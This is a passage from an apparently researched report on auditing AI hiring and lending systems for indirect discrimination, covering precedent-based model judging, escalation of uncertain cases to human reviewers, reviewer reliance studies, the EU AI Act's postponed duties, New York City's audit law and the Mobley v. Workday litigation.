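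*Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared ten language models with a court, using 1,000 real decisions about the right to a fair trial. GPT-5.4-mini coded each decision by 45 yes-or-no features. A statistical model using those features ranked a random violation above a random non-violation about 71% of the time, so much of what influenced the court was either missing from the features or did not combine in a simple way. The similarity between the language models' weighting of the features and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern of weights. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, but it may have benefited from having coded the features itself.

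Once the table is complete, ordinary software should do the comparison. Zhang, Gray and colleagues gave six models 253 pairs of coded trade secret cases for each task. Every model listed the distinctions perfectly, but the five reasoning models found the exact set of significant distinctions only 11% to 34% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the researchers produced their answer key with a program that applies the definitions, so an auditor has little reason to use a language model for this step.

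### Case repositories and case law grounding

Outside legal research, people have used cases mainly to guide chatbots and content moderation. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, propose building a collection of cases in four steps:

1. Researchers collect real questions that people might ask an AI system. For legal advice, they gathered 33.
2. Experts identify what makes a response appropriate. Twenty legal experts did this in six workshops, naming considerations such as the user's location and whether children were involved.
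3. A language model writes variations of each question along those lines.
4. Members of the public rate possible responses and correct badly written cases.

*Case Repositories* describes a process but does not test whether the finished repository improves a model's behaviour. It also leaves the final ratings to the public, which makes sense for judging whether a chatbot is polite but less so for deciding whether a hiring rule is lawful.

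In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) gave people and models past cases to use as precedents, whereas Delage and colleagues gave a model articles of the penal code. For each new decision, software retrieves the 15 most similar past cases, a person or model marks which of them are true precedents, and the outcomes of those precedents determine the decision. Chen and Zhang compared this method with written guidelines on two tasks: moderating comments for three Reddit communities and rating toxicity as two groups of people would.

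Precedents significantly improved accuracy in four of the five groups. People's accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points and models' by 21 to 33. The improvement depended on the precedents being binding. In those four groups, when people saw the same past cases but could decide freely, they did no better than with guidelines. Binding precedents may help because it is easier to say whether two cases are alike than to say what the answer should be.

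Accuracy here meant matching what the community had decided, so its earlier decisions were bound to be informative. The advantage of precedents also seems to depend on how good the rules are. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared rules and precedents on posts from the social network Bluesky. With Gemini 3.5 and a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best setup using rules had an F1 score of 0.60 and the best using precedents had 0.59. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. Precedents cost about three times as much. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so the 0.01 difference is not meaningful.

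Bluesky's policy, as the researchers assembled it, runs to about 3,000 words, and its detailed instructions improved the models' scores considerably. The legal test for justification is a single sentence with several vague words, so precedents should be more useful for applying it than for applying Bluesky's policy, if enough of them exist.

### What past cases do to a model's decision

A developer can also put past cases into a model's prompt and let it decide a new one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, found that this has two separate effects. They chose 65 borderline requests under nine public policies. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a video game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request after seeing three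 past cases that were nearly identical to it.

Changing the recorded outcomes of the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 42 percentage points. For the video game, approvals rose from none out of six to all six. When the researchers removed the outcomes, the model approved requests 26 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the requests looked weaker by comparison. The effect was about the same for requests that human annotators would have approved and for those they would have denied, so the model was not simply becoming more accurate.

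An auditor of a hiring system will rarely find a decided case nearly identical to the one at hand. When Yao and colleagues used past cases that resembled a different request under the same policy, the recorded outcomes moved approvals by only 9 points, while the facts moved them by 22. If the same holds for discrimination cases, showing a model the Greek height rule could make a milder rule look acceptable by contrast, even though the Greek rule was unlawful. A company could exploit this by filling the file with flagrant cases. The experiment used refund requests and a fast model with its reasoning switched off, so someone should test the effect on legal files before relying on it.

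Naming the right precedents for a model does not solve the problem either. In the Strasbourg study, Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of the cases the Court had cited in each judgment, but its predictions were still only slightly better than always answering "violation".

### CECA

Sarkar's paper on financial promotions includes a method that shows exactly how much each example contributed to a verdict. CECA, short for Calibrated Exemplar-Cluster Assessment, divides a standard into parts, such as fair fees or the customer's capacity to bear a loss. Each part has positive examples, which meet the standard, and negative examples, which don't. Software turns every text into a list of numbers and measures how similar a new text is to each example. The score for one part is:

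ρ = σ(average similarity to positive examples − average similarity to negative examples)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The overall score, ŝ, is a weighted average of the parts, with weights w:

ŝ = Σ(w × ρ) / Σw

Sarkar then converts ŝ into a probability, s = σ(a × ŝ + b), choosing a and b on 20 practice scenarios.

Suppose the description of the CV screener has similarities of 0.62 and 0.58 to two lawful practices, and 0.55 and 0.57 to two unlawful ones. The averages are 0.60 and 0.56, so ρ = σ(0.04) = 0.510. Without the first lawful practice, ρ = σ(0.02) = 0.505, so including it adds 0.005. An applicant could see which example helped the company most and argue that it doesn't belong in the set.

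In Sarkar's tests of the version that counted keywords, removing the most influential example changed the final score about ten times as much as removing a random one. It reversed the verdict in 4% of scenarios. But the verdicts were little or no better than chance, which limits the value of knowing exactly why the method reached them. The keyword version was right 52% to 54% of the time on the original scenarios, and the three versions that measured similarity of meaning were right 50% of the time. When judging whether fees were fair, one of those three ranked a compliant promotion above a non-compliant one only 3% of the time.

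The same removal test is more informative on the factor table. If each of the four factors must favour one side or the other, there are 16 possible cases. The four precedents settle six of them, two for the claimant and four for the employer. Removing Homer's case changes nothing, because the Finnish case settles the same two. Removing the German case leaves no precedent for the employer, so an auditor should check its coding first.

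### Too few precedents

So even with only four factors, ten of the 16 possible cases remain open, including the screener. With ten factors, there would be 1,024 possible cases. Content moderators have far more decided cases to work with. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that compares each post with a library of 40,000 decided ones. The system finds the 16 most similar cases and labels the post by a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. If none is, a person decides.

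The available precedents also conflict. The Greek Council of State upheld the 1.70 m rule in 2008 and rejected it in 2021, so the same factors point to opposite outcomes. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, shows that a version of the reason model still gives sensible results when past cases conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* handles conflicts by taking into account each decision's date and court as well as the facts. In the Greek example, an auditor would prefer the 2021 decision because it came later and from the full court.

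Conflicts are harder to spot when they come from differences between judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The researchers also checked a sample of decisions that no simple rule could predict, and all of them involved recording errors or facts missing from the data, such as charges in another county. Bail hearings are quick, and reasoned judgments on discrimination may be more consistent, but a factor table with a missing fact would be misleading in the same way.

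National differences further limit the table's usefulness. The German decision does not bind a British or Greek tribunal. Even within the EU, national courts usually decide whether a practice is justified, and that is the outcome an auditor wants to compare.

Precedents can also become outdated. When the platform changes its policy, Lu and colleagues can relabel the cases in their library, because the platform sets the policy. An auditor can't relabel a court's judgment and may have to wait years for a court to revisit it. Meanwhile the facts can change, as they did in Finland when a credit register gave lenders an easier way to check incomes.

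Only one of the four precedents, the Finnish one, concerns an automated score. The others give no guidance on facts that could matter for an algorithm, such as whether the company searched for a less discriminatory model or told rejected applicants which feature had counted against them.

### Equality bodies, hypothetical cases and disagreement

Equality bodies and specialist tribunals can add cases about software. The Finnish decision came from a specialist tribunal, and the Dutch exam-proctoring decision from a human rights institute. But the Dutch case was decided on whether the software had caused one student's delays, so it doesn't address justification. The Finnish tribunal found direct discrimination, so its reasoning may not apply to an indirect claim. These decisions can help identify factors that older cases lack, but there are too few of them to fill the table.

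Experts could also write the missing cases. Lawyers have long tested rules against invented facts, and *Whatever Happened to Hypotheticals?* (Bench-Capon, 2023) discusses how to bring this practice back into computer models of legal argument. For the screener, discrimination lawyers could write the ten open cases, changing one factor at a time. In one version, a recruiter reads each applicant's whole CV before rejecting anyone. In another, most employers in the field use the same screener, so an applicant with a low score loses far more than one interview. A panel would then decide each case, much as Feng and colleagues' public raters judge chatbot responses.

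This would solve the problem of coverage but not of authority, since a panel's decision binds nobody. It could also mislead a model, because Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a model will often copy the recorded outcome of a near-identical case, and hypothetical cases written around one screener would be near-identical by design. The library should therefore mark these cases as hypothetical and record how the panel split, so that a five-to-four vote doesn't look like settled law.

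The most promising use of cases doesn't require the panel to agree. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) built a system in which people write a policy together by discussing and voting on specific cases. It helps them see whether they disagree about the policy's wording or about what should happen in a case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that people may agree on a case even when they can't agree on the principle behind it.

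The company with the CV screener could show the German case and Homer's case to recruiters, employees and lawyers, and ask which is closer to its own and why. If they disagree about whether the study of past recruits counts as evidence, a larger study might resolve the disagreement. If they accept the study but disagree about whether the company should have asked applicants to explain their gaps, more data on recruits won't help. The company could still start asking, which would remove the factor that most helps the applicant's case.

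## Passing uncertain cases to people

When neither a model judge nor the precedents can settle a question, it can still go to a person. *Escalation* means passing a case from an automated process to a person, usually because the process is uncertain. The word covers two arrangements. A CV screener may pass an application to a recruiter when its result is uncertain, or an auditor unsure whether the company can justify using the screener may ask a discrimination lawyer. The recruiter decides about one applicant at a time, perhaps in a few minutes, and does so many times a day. The lawyer considers a practice that affects every applicant, and doesn't have to assess any of them individually.

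### Abstention and friction

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of involving a human decision-maker when a model's prediction about someone is uncertain. Under *selective abstention*, the system withholds the prediction and the decision-maker decides without it. Under *selective friction*, the decision-maker sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

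Both need a measure of uncertainty, and the paper uses Shannon entropy:

H = −[p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)]

For a loan, p is the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. H is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and 1 bit when p is 0.5. The lender picks a threshold and passes every applicant whose H is above it to a person. A threshold of 0.9 bits covers values of p between about 0.32 and 0.68, and lowering it to 0.8 bits widens the range to about 0.24 to 0.76.

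The formula suits a lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay, as the paper assumes, but many lenders want better odds. If the cut-off is a 90% chance of repayment, borderline applicants have p close to 0.9, where entropy is only about 0.47 bits. The system would flag applicants with p near 0.5, whom the lender was going to refuse anyway, and miss the borderline ones. Such a lender should measure distance from its own cut-off instead.

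### The escalation rule as a contested practice

Sargeant and colleagues argue that an entropy threshold can be indirectly discriminatory under the Equality Act, even though it applies to everyone and mentions no protected characteristic. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are under-represented in their training data, so abstention sends more of those applicants to manual review. They wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues consider this enough to establish a particular disadvantage.

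The lender would then have to justify the rule. Reducing wrongful refusals is a plausible aim, but abstention serves it only if unaided people make fewer mistakes on these cases than the model would. The lender would also have to explain why it could not recalibrate the model, use friction or set a different threshold for each group. (The last of these would risk direct discrimination, like a lower cut-off for women alone.)

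Suppose the process gets 5% of confident cases wrong and 20% of escalated ones. It escalates 10% of group A and 25% of group B:

total error for A = 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 6.5%

total error for B = 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%

Group B suffers more mistakes, but this doesn't yet show that escalation harmed it, because the escalated cases were the hard ones. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its best guess is wrong at least 32% of the time for anyone above the 0.9-bit threshold. The comparison that matters is therefore between the reviewers and the model on the same cases:

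| Who decides the uncertain cases | Error on those cases | Total error, A | Total error, B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reviewers | 20% | 6.5% | 8.75% | 2.25 |
| The model | 32% | 7.7% | 11.75% | 4.05 |
| Poor reviewers | 40% | 8.5% | 13.75% | 5.25 |

Good reviewers help both groups, especially B, although B's applicants still wait longer. If the reviewers are poor, both groups end up worse off and the gap widens. When a lender reports only the gap of 2.25 points, readers can't tell which of these is happening.

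The model's probabilities may also be wrong for one group in particular. Suppose it gives some people in group B a 60% chance of repayment when 90% of them would repay. Approving them all would be a mistake 10% of the time, so sending them to reviewers who err 20% of the time would double the errors. Sargeant and colleagues think a claimant's case is stronger here, because the lender could have corrected the model.

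The paper's legal argument favours friction over abstention. Flags affect the same people as abstention would, but everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still sees the prediction. The paper does not claim that friction leads to better decisions. In its most worrying scenario, the model leans towards approval, but the loan officer sees a flag and refuses the loan. An officer who reads the flag as a warning about the applicant will refuse more people from whichever group gets more flags.

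American courts already use something like friction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if each report carried written warnings about the tool's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have few ways to evaluate the tool and the score may anchor their thinking.

### What reviewers do with a model's advice

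The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained models on the results. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans.

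The professionals followed the two models equally often. Working alone, they favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

This is discouraging for selective friction, because the researchers had told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But that was a general warning given before the task, and a flag on a particular case might work better. The experiment also paid participants according to how their chosen candidates performed, and for most participants, following either model would have paid best. An employer that rewards recruiters only for results creates much the same incentive.

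The professionals did not always follow the model. Even when the grades clearly favoured one candidate, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time, and their own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices as much with a model as without one. They therefore adopted some of the generic model's bias and overrode some of the fair model's advice to follow their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the model. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

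Other experiments have found that people rely on AI much more heavily. *BiasLab* (2026) describes one in which people chose equally across racial groups without AI, but followed a race-biased model's preferences up to 90% of the time. This is so far from 55% that a company can't assume either figure applies to its own reviewers and has to measure how often they follow the model.

A field study from Denmark is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a CV database and contact suitable people. A model first shows the recruiters 100 recommended candidates, whom they can ignore. The table shows the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 would be parity.

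| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| All contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |

The best evidence for oversight comes from the vacancies where recruiters checked the model's list. For those jobs, the model's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the recruiters' picks from the same lists had a ratio of 0.79. Recruiters and the model together also had a higher ratio than recruiters alone (0.85 against 0.81), but this advantage is less certain because recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the vacancy's sector and difficulty. The ratios also partly reflect which occupations had vacancies, because the comparison pool was every available CV.

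Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, while the professionals in the Commission's experiment saw each candidate's gender and nationality. That may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Employers could easily try hiding those details.

Overrides can also make decisions less accurate. Sargeant and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already better off. A small minority of decision-makers beat the model on both accuracy and equity, but nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance. *Unequal Uncertainty* presents this as evidence about lenders, but the study examined American bail judges, so its findings apply to loan officers only by analogy.

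### What the law requires of reviewers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), Article 14 requires these systems to be designed to let people interpret and override their outputs and to counter automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for recruiters, with questions such as who is responsible for oversight and which anomalies the system must report to them.

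*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers risks to fundamental rights, so a reviewer has to consider EU discrimination law and can't just check the system against the provider's chosen fairness metric. It also points out that this law depends heavily on context, which makes it hard to say what the unbiased decision would have been and whether the machine swayed the reviewer away from it. A recruiter with a few minutes per application cannot work through questions that divided Greece's highest administrative court. The company would do better to ask a lawyer beforehand and give recruiters instructions based on the answer, for example to ask about any employment gap before rejecting someone for it.

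UK law has become more permissive. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK version of the GDPR right on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Companies may now generally make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. Stricter conditions apply if they use special categories of data, which include health and ethnic origin but not sex or age. Companies must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

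Those data protection safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start, so a company has an incentive to add a reviewer who approves everything. Sargeant and colleagues observe that this incentive is in tension with the Equality Act, because the reviewer may exempt the company from the safeguards but also make biased overrides for which the company is liable.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it lets ministers do so by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), until the end of May. The regulator's draft impact assessment mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The regulator also thinks many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, according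 to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether the reviewer agreed, and why. These records can expose some token reviews. By the earlier arithmetic, a well-calibrated model is wrong in at least 32% of cases above a 0.9-bit uncertainty threshold. A reviewer who agrees with it in 99% of those cases either isn't looking or has no information to add, so the review achieves very little.

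Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality in their work. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased, and the claimant did not have to prove that it was.

### Referring a legal question

An auditor who uses a model judge needs a rule for when to stop trusting it and call a lawyer. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer one that comes with a statistical guarantee. They tested it on judges that compared summaries and chatbot answers, a much easier task than proportionality. The guarantee is:

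P(judge agrees with people | judge's confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here λ is the lowest confidence at which the auditor accepts a verdict, and α is the share of disagreement the auditor will tolerate. The method finds λ as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of cases that people have already decided.
2. Set λ very high and count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that pass.
3. Work out the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
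4. Lower λ step by step, and stop before that rate exceeds α.

If a model's confidence in a case is below the threshold, the case goes to a stronger model with its own threshold. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and an auditor could send the case to a person. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, which was 90% in the experiments.

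On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement and 500 calibration cases, the system answered 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. The models were badly overconfident, so trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence reached 85% answered 95% of cases but met the target in only 0.1% of runs.

Jung and colleagues get better confidence estimates by showing the model a few past choices by each of several annotators and having it predict what each would say. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This method roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error. The system also left the right cases unanswered, since human annotators agreed with one another less often on those (82% of the time) than on the ones it answered (90%).

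Legal experts are too expensive to decide 500 files. For 90% agreement with 90% probability, the formula requires at least 22 confident verdicts with no disagreements, or 91 with five. If a panel decides the 100 invented case files proposed earlier and the judge is confident about 63 of them, the judge may disagree with the panel on at most two of those 63.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over the cases the judge answers. A judge that agrees with lawyers on 90% of age claims and 40% of disability claims agrees with them on 85% overall if nine claims in ten concern age. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration set. The method still worked when the researchers calibrated it on some chatbots and tested it on others, but going from hiring files to housing files would be a bigger change.

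The most serious obstacle is the human standard, which Jung and colleagues define as the majority view. That view is unstable when experts disagree. If 60% of discrimination lawyers would find a practice disproportionate, a random panel of nine would have a majority for that view only about 73% of the time. A judge that always gave the more common opinion would still disagree with more than a quarter of panels, so no confidence threshold could achieve 90% agreement on questions like this. A well-calibrated system would send all of these questions to people, even though they are the ones an auditor most wanted help with.

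### Confident mistakes

Escalation also depends on whether the automated stage can detect that it might be wrong. Sarkar's tests of financial promotions included a cheap two-stage system, or cascade, in which a keyword counter scored each promotion and sent it to a model judge only if the score fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The counter sent 89% of cases to the judge. On ordinary promotions, the cascade was 94% accurate in deciding whether they were "fair, clear and not misleading", compared with 96% for the judge alone.

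On the promotions with added reassuring statements, the model judge alone still did well under that standard, but the cascade scored 0%. The keyword counter misclassified every one with high confidence, so none reached the judge. The set was small, probably 13 promotions, but the failure follows from the design, because any case the first stage gets wrong with high confidence never reaches the second.

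A company could face the same problem with applicants or vendors who learn what its screener rates highly, and an auditor could face it with an employer who writes persuasive files. Sending a random sample of confident cases to a person helps to find common mistakes. If a reviewer checks 60 and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 5%. Sampling is less useful for finding rare mistakes. If 1% of cases are gamed, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance of containing any. The right to contest a decision lets the affected person start a review however confident the model was, but she has to know about the decision and suspect that something is wrong with it.

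### Who should answer

The professionals in the Commission's study tended to see themselves as representing their employer. A company's own lawyer may do the same when asked whether its hiring tool is justified, so an auditor should ask someone outside the company.

Some researchers would also ask the people a system affects. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, had people without AI expertise assess a credit-rating model, each in a session of nearly two hours. The participants chose which features to check for unfairness, which metric to use for each, and how much unfairness to accept. The main analysis covers 26 participants.

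Participants chose six features on average. They chose gender, foreign worker status and age most often, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics that experts use most. Twenty people used different metrics for different features. For the most common pairings of feature and metric, the average tolerance was about 3% to 6%, stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts often allow.

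These answers don't supply a legal standard. Telephone ownership is not a protected characteristic, and the sample was small, mostly young and highly educated. The strict tolerances would also be hard to enforce. The model's test set had 200 people, and if they were split into two groups of 100 with approval rates of about 70%, the margin of error on the difference between the rates would be about 13 percentage points.

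The participants' reasons are more useful than their numbers. Several objected to the telephone feature because it had nothing to do with repaying a loan, and one called it "nonsense". In legal terms, they had identified a possible contested practice and doubted its suitability, which is a good start if people without a registered number are disproportionately from one ethnic group. Four others cared mainly about whether the model used facts relevant to affording a loan. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis because these participants were not assessing outcomes, but courts consider a similar question when they assess justification.

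Ten of the 26 participants changed their priorities by the end of the session, and nine said the metrics took a lot of time and effort to understand. An auditor would probably learn more by asking such people how a refusal would affect them, and whether the lender has any good reason to want a telephone number, than by asking them to choose between equalized odds and predictive parity.

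## Auditing a deployed system under current law

No EU-wide law yet requires a private employer to test a CV screener for indirect discrimination before using it, but the ban on indirect discrimination already covers the screener. Once a rejected applicant has made a prima facie case, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, which will have little evidence to offer if it has never tested the screener. For now, the main practical reason to audit is to prepare for that burden.

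### The EU's postponed duties

For high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, Article 10 of the AI Act will require the provider, usually the vendor, to examine its data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take steps against them. Article 27 will require some users to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers.

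Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. According to its preamble, the date was moved because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on managing bias. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act requirements it covers. That will help providers, since the Act prescribes no fairness metric. But the presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a judge hearing a sex discrimination claim under the 2006 directive would still have to decide whether the practice was justified.

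If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a screener model before the deadline, it may keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A vendor that discovers a bias in late 2027 therefore has a reason to prefer a small fix over a redesign.

The omnibus did bring one change forward. Testing for ethnic or disability bias requires data on ethnicity or health, which EU data protection law restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a, already in force, extends this to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. The European Union attached conditions, and three of them affect how an audit works:

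- The company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The ban on sharing complicates audits because the employer has the applicants' information, while the vendor understands the model. An employer that has asked applicants about their ethnicity can't send the answers to the vendor, but it could run the analysis itself and send only totals. Deletion creates a different problem, since a court may want to know whether a gap has lasted for years. The company can keep a table of counts for each period and model version, as long as the groups are large enough that no one can identify individuals.

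Article 4a permits employers to test but explicitly does not require them to. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that the permission remain limited to "strictly necessary" data processing, and the final text uses those words.

### Equality bodies

Every EU country has at least one public body that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Two 2024 directives set minimum standards for these bodies, and national law must comply by June 2026. The bodies must be able to open inquiries, give opinions or decisions on cases, and take part in court proceedings. These powers matter for software because a person rejected by a scoring system, as with the Finnish credit score, rarely has the means to investigate it alone.

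Under Article 77 of the AI Act, authorities that protect fundamental rights can access the documents that the Act requires companies to keep. If those documents are not enough to establish a breach, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, to organise a technical test. The European Union changed the procedure in 2026 so that requests for documents also go through this regulator, which must answer without undue delay.

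Article 77 will be of limited use against a CV screener until December 2027, because the duty to produce most of the relevant documents does not start until then. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly. In Britain, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, the Equality and Human Rights Commission can hold inquiries, investigate suspected breaches and demand documents.

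### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants in the city about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5, well below four-fifths, and keep using the tool. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance or whether an alternative exists.

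An employer may sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several of the vendor's customers. Suppose ten employers of equal size select men at the same rate, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.95 at nine of them and 0.60 at the tenth. The pooled ratio is about 0.92, and the tenth employer could publish that figure as its own.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer with a bad result therefore has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply, so the published ratios may make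 hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city must find violations before it can impose them. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found one problem.

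### Federal retreat and state law

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles employment discrimination, then told staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

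The 1991 statute that wrote disparate impact into employment law remains in force. A rejected applicant can still sue, but has to pay for the statistics and experts that the agency might once have provided.

Several states have moved the other way. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025 and treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a substitute for a protected characteristic. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, though they can presumably still argue that the job requires what the software measured.

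### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected for all of them, sometimes within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. The case is the broadest American test so far of whether a vendor is responsible for what its model does in other companies' hiring.

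According to a May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting and reports the result to the employer in words such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to approach. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

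Discrimination law in the United States mainly binds employers, employment agencies and their agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she nevertheless accepted that Workday could be an agent, because its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that she rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claim continue.

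In May 2025 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), she found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

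In her latest substantive ruling, on 22 June 2026, she held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when both the applicant and the job are outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. For similar reasons, she struck out a new theory that treated Workday as a direct employer (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

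These rulings decide what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has found that Workday's software disadvantages anyone, and Workday denies that it does.

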